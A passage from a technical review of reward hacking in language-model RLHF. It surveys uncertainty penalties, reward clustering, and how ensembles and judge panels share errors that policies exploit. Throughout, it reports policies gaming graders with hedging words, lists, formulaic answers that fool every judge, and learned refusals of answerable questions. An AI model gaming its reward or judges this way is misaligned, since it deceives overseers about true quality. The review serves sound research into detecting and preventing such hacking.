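Hahami and colleagues report no experiments. Their only plot of results shows the formulas applied to an invented ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect output a high score. The derivation shows what each rule assumes, but it is not evidence that $1/(2\beta)$ is a good penalty strength.

An existing experiment suggests that the formula can make the penalty far too strong. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with a KL coefficient of $\beta=0.01$ and a penalty strength of $\lambda=0.1$. The formula would set $\lambda$ to 50, which is 500 times as large. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ limits both the policy's movement and the adversary in their derivation, and that they use one value for both only for simplicity. If the coefficient that limits the adversary is $c\beta$ instead, the penalty strength becomes $1/(2c\beta)$, and the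 developer has to choose $c$. Coste and colleagues' setting corresponds to $c=500$.

A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. For Gaussian scores, the typical error in a variance estimated from five reward models is $\sqrt{2/4}$, or 71% of the true value, and reducing it to 35% takes 17 models. This error doesn't average out over training as random noise would, because the same five models score every output. If all five give some kind of bad output a similarly high score, the policy can learn to produce it without a penalty.

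### Good answers that look unfamiliar

The penalty lowers an output's score when the reward models disagree about it, whether the output is bad or merely unusual. Suppose an unusual answer, better than the ordinary honest one in the earlier example, gets scores of 1.65, 0.55 and 0.35. Its mean is 0.85, and its variance is the same as the exploit's. With $\lambda=0.5$ it scores 0.69, below the ordinary answer's 0.73, and under the minimum rule it scores only 0.35. Only a $\lambda$ between about 0.21 and 0.36 ranks the unusual answer first, the ordinary answer second and the exploit last. If the unusual answer's mean were 0.80, like the exploit's, no value of $\lambda$ would produce that ranking.

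Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may be too cautious about good outputs that differ only slightly from the training data. In their runs, the penalty raised the gold score but lowered the proxy score, possibly, they think, because it discourages the policy from exploring unfamiliar outputs of any quality. A theoretical result suggests the same weakness. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves a limit on how far an answer chosen by a cautious estimate falls short of the best one, but the limit is tight only if the reward model's training data cover the best answers well.

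Zhang and colleagues argue that penalizing each output separately is more cautious than necessary. Suppose two reward models score answer A at 1.0 and 0.4, answer B at 0.4 and 1.0, and a bland answer C at 0.5 each. If each answer is given the lower of its two scores, A and B get 0.4 and C ranks first with 0.5. But a policy that produces A and B equally often averages 0.7 under either model, while one that always produces C averages 0.5. The minimum rule uses the second model's score for A and the first model's score for B, and if one of the models is correct throughout, one of those scores is too low.

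Their own method, AdvPO, instead looks for the single plausible reward function under which the policy as a whole does worst. Evaluators preferred its summaries to those of a policy with a separate penalty for each output by 67% to 30%. But some of that gain comes from AdvPO also comparing the policy with a set of good reference answers. The full method beat a version without these answers by 74% to 17%.

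A developer can also reduce the influence of an uncertain score without lowering it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a group of four answers to a request for a brief tip. A wordy answer full of buzzwords got a score of 20.0 and an advantage of +1.66. It pulled the group's mean up to 9.0, so a concise, useful answer with a score of 8.0 got an advantage of −0.15. Their reward model outputs a range for each score, and their version of GRPO gives less weight to answers with wide ranges. They report less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets. They calibrate the ranges on data like the reward model's training data. Their guarantee assumes that new outputs come from the same source, but training moves the policy away from it.

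### How strong the penalty should be

Experiments differ on how much the strength of the penalty matters. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked about equally well. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that the strength mattered more. With no penalty, PPO performed about as well as it did with an ordinary reward model. A strength of 10 gave the best results, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. A stronger penalty may lower the proxy score even as quality improves, so developers need some gold measure to tune the strength, at least on a sample of outputs.

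In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested the penalty's strength in best-of-$n$ selection. They trained a small network, using only answers to grade-school mathematics problems, to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical answers. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unusual, so the size of the error serves as the penalty. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidate answers per problem.

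| Answer chosen by | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 71.2% without a penalty to 81.0% with 80% of the weight on the penalty. On the two harder sets, the reward model was misleading, and the best method ignored the reward and picked the most typical answer. The best penalty strength therefore depended on how bad the reward model was, which a developer often won't know in advance.

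Typical answers also tended to follow the required format, which may account for part of the gain. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. These tasks have short, checkable answers, and a typical answer is often correct. For research ideas or fiction, preferring the most typical output could do much more harm.

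### Overlap with the KL penalty

Yu and colleagues trained their small network on the language model's own answers, so their penalty measures distance from what that model usually writes. A KL penalty limits a similar distance, so the two can partly replace each other. In the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues, an ensemble with a cautious rule still needed a KL penalty, but one only a twentieth as large as a single reward model needed.

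The two penalties differ most when an exploit is rare. An uncertainty penalty can apply in full the first time the exploit appears, whereas the KL penalty starts small and grows as the exploit spreads. The KL penalty on a single output is $\beta\log\bigl(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)\bigr)$, which depends only on how much the output's probability has changed. If an exploit goes from one in a million outputs to two in a million, its penalty is $0.69\beta$, the same as for a common answer that has become twice as likely. The penalty reaches $13.1\beta$ when the exploit makes up half of all outputs. Zhai and colleagues point out that the penalty can even be negative for a bad output, if the policy is less likely to produce it than the starting model was.

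In the formula from Hahami and colleagues, $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$, so the uncertainty penalty gets weaker as the KL penalty gets stronger. That fits the results of Coste and colleagues, whose cautious rules outperformed a single reward model most when the KL penalty was small. Using both penalties at full strength penalizes a good but unusual answer twice.

### Whether uncertainty tracks error

All of these methods depend on the estimated uncertainty being higher where the reward model is more wrong. Disagreement is easy to find. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), scoring layers trained on the same data gave different scores to the same answers on prompts about chat, safety and reasoning. But disagreement alone doesn't show that the scores differ most where they are least accurate.

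*RewardUQ* tested this more directly by comparing ensembles of small scoring networks, ensembles of adapters, dropout, and a statistical estimate from the final layer. A prediction about which of two answers was better counted as confident if the method's ranges for their scores did not overlap. The researchers measured how often confident predictions matched human preferences. No method was consistently best across training datasets and model sizes. The choice of base model mattered more, and methods that left the base model unchanged did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. Gains from larger models diminished, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

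The tests used a fixed benchmark, not reinforcement learning, in which a policy searches for outputs with high scores. Zhang and colleagues did collect outputs during PPO and found that their uncertainty estimate rose with the gap between proxy and gold scores. But the estimate and the gap both tend to rise during training. An estimate could therefore follow the gap over a whole run and still fail to separate exploits from honest answers within a single GRPO group, where the advantages depend on that separation.

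*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found this kind of problem in world models, which predict what will happen after an action, such as where a pushed block will end up. The models in each ensemble shared one fixed network that turned images into features. Their disagreement tracked errors in the predicted features fairly well, but barely tracked errors in the block's physical position. The number of steps since the start of a prediction ranked the physical errors just as well as disagreement did, and disagreement was much less informative when comparing predictions at the same step. After ten steps of unfamiliar actions, the physical error was 2.6 times as large as with familiar ones, while disagreement was only 1.2 times as large.

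The same figures may not apply to reward models, but ensembles of scoring layers on one fixed network have the same structure. Each layer receives only the features that the network computes. If those features are the same for a real citation and an invented one, each layer will give both citations the same score, and any penalty on disagreement will be the same for both.

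## Coarser scores from an uncertain reward model

An uncertainty penalty lowers a reward model's score for an answer when that score is uncertain. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use a similar uncertainty estimate to decide when the difference between two answers' scores is too small to mean anything, and then give both answers the same reward. The policy therefore gains nothing from such differences, much as the Ladder kept competitors from exploiting small gains on a leaderboard.

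### Different scores for equally good answers

The paper's example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1, a leading reward model, scored Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Barbora Strýcová −1.7. It gave −8.2 to Hsieh Su-wei, who won the women's doubles with Strýcová, and −15.4 and −19.3 to the men's doubles champions, Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah. All five answers are correct. Jack Sock, who did not win, got −18.8, higher than Farah's score.

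Viswanathan and colleagues call this habit of giving different scores to equally good answers oversensitivity. Benchmarks for reward models rarely detect it, because most of them only test whether a good answer outscores a bad one. The researchers therefore use two measures. Let $u$ be an answer's true quality, $r$ its score, and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance below which a difference in scores counts as a tie. For two answers $a$ and $b$,

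$$D(\varepsilon)=P\bigl(r(a)>r(b)+\varepsilon \mid u(a)>u(b)\bigr),\qquad \operatorname{Spec}(\varepsilon)=P\bigl(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\varepsilon \mid u(a)=u(b)\bigr).$$

$D$ is discriminative ability, the share of unequal pairs in which the better answer scores clearly higher. Specificity is the share of equal pairs that count as ties, so oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

ArmoRM, another reward model, gave six correct Wimbledon answers 0.084, 0.074, 0.048, 0.042, 0.032 and 0.031, and two wrong ones 0.035 and 0.031. With scores within 0.008 of each other treated as ties, the correct answer scores higher in 7 of the 12 pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer, so discriminative ability is 58%. Only 3 of the 16 pairs whose answers are both correct or both wrong are ties, so specificity is 19%. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 reached a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity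 of 25%.

GRPO applies no tolerance to score differences. If the answers in a group are Djokovic, Strýcová, Hsieh and Cabal, Skywork V1's scores give them advantages of +0.93, +0.86, −0.27 and −1.52, although all four are correct. GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing this step raised a policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6% when a reward model did the scoring, but made little difference with exact pass-or-fail rewards in mathematics.

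A policy can learn such preferences even if they have nothing to do with quality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to favor answers containing those words over other answers to the same problem. The habit also spread to answers produced without instructions to be nerdy.

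Wang, Li and colleagues (*Pref-GRPO*, 2025) found a similar problem in image generators, whose pictures became unnaturally dark or oversaturated as their scores rose. They replaced the scores with win rates from comparisons between the images in a group, and reported less reward hacking. But win rates can't represent ties. If four images are equally good and the comparison model slightly prefers darker ones, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the darkest image gets an advantage of +1.34.

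### What a well-placed threshold can do

Suppose answers are either good ($u=1$) or bad ($u=0$), and the reward model's score is

$$r=s\,u+d+\eta,$$

where $s$ is the gap between the average good score and the average bad score, $d$ is a constant, and $\eta$ is spread uniformly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. Viswanathan and colleagues call $\eta$ noise, but it is a fixed function of the answer that a policy can learn, such as a bonus for a certain style. It is therefore a systematic error.

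Every good answer outscores every bad one here, but two good answers almost never get the same score. With the tolerance measured in units of $s$, the distribution of the difference between two uniform amounts gives

$$D(\varepsilon)=1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2},\qquad \operatorname{Spec}(\varepsilon)=1-(1-\varepsilon)^2.$$

A higher tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability. The average of the two is

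$$\frac12+\varepsilon-\frac34\varepsilon^2,$$

which is 1/2 with no tolerance and peaks at 5/6 when $\varepsilon=2/3$. A threshold halfway between the two average scores does better. It turns every good score into 1 and every bad score into 0, so both measures, and their average, equal 1.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that true quality has only two levels, that the score rises linearly with quality, that the error has the same spread at both levels, and that the error never exceeds half the score gap between them. The last assumption rules out the worst kind of reward hacking, because the highest-scoring answer is always good. A policy that maximizes the original score would lose variety or pick up a strange style, but it would not produce bad answers.

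The developer also has to know where the threshold belongs. If it is too high by a quarter of the gap, a quarter of the good answers fall below it and tie with the bad ones. With equally many good and bad pairs, the average of the two measures is then 78%, below the 5/6 that the original score reaches at its best tolerance. Thresholding does worse than that once the threshold is off by more than about 18% of the gap.

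Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that the best threshold has the higher average when the errors are Gaussian, so that good and bad scores overlap. But if the gap is twice the standard deviation of the errors, the threshold ranks only 71% of good-bad pairs correctly and turns most of the rest into ties, while the original score with no tolerance ranks 92% correctly.

### Grouping answers with dropout

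A developer doesn't know the true quality levels, so the practical method, reward clustering, estimates them separately for each group of answers:

1. The reward model scores every answer in the group.
2. It scores each answer four more times with 2% dropout.
3. The spread of these scores gives a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for answer $i$.
4. For every pair of answers, the method calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount $\Delta$.
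5. It merges the most similar answers into clusters, but only if this probability exceeds a cutoff $p^*$ for every pair in the cluster.
6. It ranks the clusters by average score and gives every answer its cluster's rank, a whole number, as the reward.

If the errors in two scores are independent and Gaussian, the probability in step 4 is

$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

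where $\mu_i$ is the estimated score of answer $i$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For Skywork V1, the researchers set $\Delta$ to 10 and $p^*$ to 0.8. Suppose dropout gives each Wimbledon answer a standard deviation of 2. The scores of Djokovic and Hsieh differ by 6.9 points, so the probability that they are equivalent is 86%, and they can share a cluster. The scores of Djokovic and Cabal differ by 14.1 points, so the probability that they are equivalent is only 7%.

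The method sorts Djokovic, Strýcová, Hsieh, Cabal, Farah, Sock and Martina Hingis (another wrong answer, with a score of −21.9) into two clusters. The first three names form the upper one, and training no longer favors Djokovic over Hsieh. Clustering removes small errors like this one, but it can increase the effect of a large error. Cabal and Farah end up in the lower cluster with the two wrong answers, and Cabal's advantage falls from −0.38 with the original scores to −0.87.

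Unlike in the earlier experiment with dropout on an image generator's reward, the developer uses randomness only to measure which differences mean nothing and doesn't pass the random scores on to the policy. (A little randomness remains, because four passes give a rough estimate and an answer near the edge of a cluster may fall on either side.)

The method still depends on two settings, $\Delta$ and $p^*$, which the researchers chose by hand for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. The values of $\Delta$ range from 0.08 for ArmoRM to 10 for the Skywork models. The dropout estimate may matter less than these choices, since using 3 or 12 passes instead of 4 made almost no difference in their tests. They didn't compare the method with simply grouping scores that lie within a fixed distance of each other.

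### Questions with several right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on these prompts, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original | Clustered | Specificity, original | Clustered |
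|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Clustering raised the average of the two measures for every model, by 1.5 to 11.4 points. Averaging four dropout scores without clustering lowered it slightly for three models and by 5.9 points for GRM, so the gain came from the ties that clustering creates, not from dropout. A simple threshold at the median score also did worse than the original scores, because it put many good and bad answers on the same side of the threshold.

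However, all four reward models did worse under the benchmark's own scoring, which gives 60% of the weight to whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one and 40% to whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. GRM fell from 67.7% to 45.1%, since a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer fails the first test. The training experiments are better evidence, because which scoring is more relevant depends on whether a policy loses more from missing a real difference or from learning a false one.

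### A planted preference for hedging

In the first training experiment, the researchers built two reward models with a known flaw. They trained the first on comparisons, 90% of which rewarded the main goal of following precise instructions and 10% of which rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The second used an 80–20 mixture. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against each reward model, with three runs per setting.

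With the 20% mixture and the original scores, the policy learned to hedge excessively and followed instructions less successfully. When asked a riddle whose answer was a casino, it wrote sentences like "You could be a Casino possibly". With clustered scores, it hedged a little more than before training but still followed the instructions. Even 10% of hedging comparisons somewhat harmed a policy trained on the original scores.

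Viswanathan and colleagues also tested clipping, which limits the most extreme 20% of scores. It worked well with the 10% mixture but failed badly with the 20% mixture. They suggest that when the flaw carries more weight, clipping may remove part of the reward for the real task instead of the reward for the exploit.

This experiment suits clustering because most comparisons rewarded the real task. Hedging was easy to learn but raised the score relatively little, so ignoring small score differences removed much of its reward.

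### Training with four real reward models

The researchers then trained the same model with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half from instruction-following and mathematics datasets and half from real chats. They did three runs for each pairing of the four reward models with a weak or strong KL penalty, and tested the resulting models on three benchmarks with checkable answers. Clustering improved scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and there was no significant difference in the other 14.

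The table shows average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. The untrained model scored 47.2%.

| Reward model | Weak KL penalty, original | Clustered | Strong KL penalty, original | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

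Clustering helped most with ArmoRM, but the trained policy still scored below the untrained model, so clustering limited the damage from a poor reward model without making that reward model useful. For GRM, the stronger KL penalty helped more than clustering. With the better Skywork models, clustering added at most 1.6 points.

The one large drop, with Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, came from one run in which the policy answered the example problems in its prompt instead of the actual question. Some runs with the original scores failed the same way. Three runs per setting are too few to rule out a moderate loss, and one such failure makes a setting's average nearly uninformative.

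All of these experiments used one base model. Gupta and Joshi note that in another study, a Llama model of the same size and generation resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Nobody yet knows whether clustering would work as well for policies that exploit their graders more readily. The extra scoring also made training take 15% longer.

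### When ties remove the signal

Viswanathan and colleagues warn that coarser scores may slow learning and so lower the best performance a policy reaches. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a possible reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They prove that if a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, training is slow even if the model ranks every answer correctly. The minimum time for a given improvement grows in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the scores at the start, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. The proof is for training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division scales small differences back up, but it can't restore a difference that clustering has removed.

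In reply, Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the source of the variance matters more than the amount. Score differences between good and bad answers help the policy learn, while differences between equally good answers mislead it. Clustering is meant to remove only the misleading differences, but it can't always distinguish them from the useful ones. ArmoRM's eight Wimbledon scores are all within 0.053 of each other, and its $\Delta$ is 0.08. Unless dropout gives the scores a standard deviation above about 0.02, all eight answers share one cluster, and the policy learns nothing from the question.

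Such groups can become common under pass-or-fail rewards. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of outputs with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69% during training, and accuracy leveled off at the same time. Wei and colleagues add small random rewards to break these ties. Clustering deliberately creates more of them, so it makes sense only if the small differences it removes are mostly false.

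### Exploits large enough to change clusters

Clustering removes the reward for an exploit only if the exploit leaves an answer in the same cluster. Several small tricks together can move an answer into a higher cluster, even if none could do so alone. If the answer is already near the top of its cluster, one small trick may be enough. In the uniform model above, if a policy finds a new trick that adds a tenth of the gap to any answer's score, one bad answer in ten crosses the threshold and gets full reward.

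An exploit that scores far above the other answers forms its own top cluster. Suppose Skywork V1 scores two failed answers at 0, an honest answer at 12 and an exploit at 60, and dropout barely changes these scores. The original scores give the exploit an advantage of +1.70 and the honest answer −0.24. With $\Delta=10$, the exploit gets rank 2, the honest answer rank 1 and the failed answers rank 0, and the advantages become +1.51 for the exploit and +0.30 for the honest answer. Ranking discards the size of the exploit's lead, so training now reinforces the honest answer too, though it still reinforces the exploit most.

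Raising $\Delta$ doesn't solve this. At $\Delta=50$, the honest answer receives the same reward as the two failures, while the exploit still receives a higher one because it is 60 points above them. Its advantage rises to +1.73, and the honest answer's falls to −0.58. Only a $\Delta$ above 60 removes the exploit's lead, and all four answers then receive the same reward.

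## Mistakes that all the graders share

Disagreement penalties and random subsets of judges protect against an exploit only if some graders score it differently from others, so they don't help when every grader makes the same mistake.

### Reward models from separate pretraining runs

The reward models in an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained language model, so they may inherit the same errors from it. To test how much this matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each copy into five reward models per task, which gave them 25 for every task and size. They compared ensembles whose five members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose five members shared one run and differed only in fine-tuning.

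The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data. At the largest size, they predicted 71.4% of people's preferences between summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when choosing the best of many candidates. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. Each model overrated its own choices, and models from the same pretraining run shared much of that overrating.

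Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-$n$ selection on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. A general language model without that training found more reward hacking, so the larger model probably shared some of the ensembles' errors.

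Some exploits earned a higher score from every member of the ensemble. After the policy was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, and people had rejected lists about as often as they had preferred them. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original post. When the policy was rewarded for factual consistency, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

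Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same weakness in dropout, which reward clustering uses to estimate uncertainty.

### Splitting the error in two

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors an ensemble can remove. In the simplest case, judge $j$ gives an output of true quality $q$ the score

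$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $c$ is the error that all the judges share on that output and $u_j$ is the error peculiar to judge $j$. Both vary from output to output with a mean of zero, and all of these errors are independent of one another. For a panel of $k$ judges with mean score $\bar r$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r-q)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{k},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{k-1}{k}\operatorname{Var}(u),$$

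where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one output. Averaging reduces only the judge-specific error. Disagreement also reflects only that error, because $c$ raises or lowers every score by the same amount.

The table shows three panels of nine judges. Every judge is equally accurate alone, with a total error variance of 1.

| Shared error | Judge-specific error | Error of the mean score | Average disagreement |
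|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Of the three panels, the one whose judges agree most produces the least accurate average, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose that panel.

An error that all the judges share cannot be corrected by analyzing their scores alone. Suppose all nine judges score an answer 0.9. Its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.2 with a shared error of 0.7. Adding any amount to an output's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, along with their mean, minimum, variance and anything else a developer could calculate from them. Afrin and Shihab conclude that identifying shared error requires either outside evidence about quality or additional assumptions.

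### Nine judges that count as two

Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the model above, it is the shared fraction of the error variance. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the mean has variance $\sigma^2\,(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$. With independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2/k$. A panel of correlated judges is therefore as accurate as a smaller panel of independent ones, of size

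$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

(Afrin and Shihab write $J$ for the number of judges, which is unrelated to Youden's index, the $J$ that measures how much signal remains after random errors.)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine language models from seven developers. On 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that specifies which answer is better, the average correlation was 0.44. The effective number of judges was therefore

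$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.44}=\frac{9}{4.52}=1.99.$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above $1/0.44$, or about 2.3. The panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5%.

On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.39 and the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items but wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Hard items can make errors coincide even among judges with nothing else in common, but difficulty explained at most about a third of the panels' shortfall in accuracy on each of the three datasets where Kohli checked.

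### How much quality a search can lose

Suppose a policy writes $K$ candidate answers and the panel's mean score picks one. Afrin and Shihab prove that the average loss in true quality, compared with the best candidate, is at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the mean score's error if errors are Gaussian, and a similar measure of spread for other errors without heavy tails. Going from 16 candidates to 256 doubles the logarithm and raises the bound by 41%.

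For 16 candidates, a single judge with an error variance of 1 gives a bound of 4.7. Nine judges with independent errors would reduce it to 1.6, but nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 reduce it only to 3.3. Even with infinitely many such judges, the bound would be 3.1, because the shared error remains.

The bound is loose. In simulations with 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, the average loss never exceeded 12% of the bound. The bound also doesn't cover a policy that changes in response to its grader's scores. Training can move the policy toward outputs on which the shared error is unusually large, so the loss could grow faster than the formula suggests.

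In a small test with real graders, averaging their scores helped modestly. Five graders chose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate, and selecting by the panel's mean score yielded a correct answer on 10%, which was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single grader. Five alternatives to the plain mean, including the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, did not reliably pick better answers.

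### Training against a panel

Suppose a developer trains $n$ reward models by the same procedure with different random choices, then finds the best policy for their mean score under a KL penalty. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that as $n$ increases, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average reward model. The gap shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many reward models.

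If the average reward model is unbiased, the policy approaches the best one possible under that KL penalty. If the average overrates lists, the policy approaches one that exploits this error. A larger ensemble can then make the exploit more dependable, because a single reward model might by chance have scored lists correctly. The theorem is no practical guide to how many reward models are enough, because the worst-case constant in the proof is about five billion with rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1. The paper doesn't test ensembles experimentally.

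Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, report a training run in which a mixed panel failed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics problems, using as the reward the log probability that a language model would reply "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. With the policy as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result with an answer key. But when they trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or describing it as the only logical conclusion.

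The researchers then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself and three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found templates that most of the judges accepted. Including the policy among its own judges may have made this easier. The researchers tested only the average, so the experiment doesn't show what a stricter rule for combining the rewards would have done.

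In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested the strictest rule, which accepts an answer only if every judge accepts it. Qwen3-4B judged its own answers to the same kind of problem, and training reinforced the ones it accepted. A required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning and kept its accuracy near 20%. Training raised the share of answers the model accepted from 72% to 94% without improving accuracy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found the same pattern when the judge was a separate, fixed model.

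Zhou then had Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges grade the wrong answers from before and after training. Before training, the three judges unanimously accepted 44% of them. If each judge had erred independently at its own rate, they would have unanimously accepted only 24%. After training, they unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and an average of 65% over three runs. Using their unanimous verdict as the training reward didn't solve the problem either.

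A proof in the same paper shows why changing the voting rule doesn't help. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and the most plausible wrong answers fool every judge. Any rule that passes unanimously accepted answers will then pass those wrong answers.

The damage depends on how many of the policy's answers are wrong. When Zhou let the policy reason in full, it solved 76% to 88% of the problems. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's true accuracy was then 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 in the main experiment.

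Shared errors can also mislead researchers who use another language model as the gold grader. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies learned to produce outputs that exploited their training judges and also scored well on common benchmarks that use language-model judges. A language model also assigned the gold scores in the Rubric Dropout experiments, so exploits that fooled both that model and the training judge could have gone undetected.

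### Correct answers that every judge rejects

Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. At the default setting, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter settings, including one at which each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

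Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly before training, but the strict judge rejected 11 of the 12. After 120 training steps, the policy answered "I don't know" to 98% of the held-out questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, including one about the capital of the Roman Empire. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the correct capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

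The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct for the Roman Republic, so missing knowledge was not the problem either. The strict setting required more than 98%.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied a judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting, and changed only its verdicts on the 12 correct training answers. The policy refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

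Using a panel of judges didn't prevent the refusals. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers. The two models trained with it refused 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals of former states that they could previously answer.

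A policy can get around a checker that rejects "0.5" by writing "1/2". If the checker rejects its answer to a question about the capital of the Roman Empire, the policy has no such alternative and can avoid the rejection only by declining to answer.

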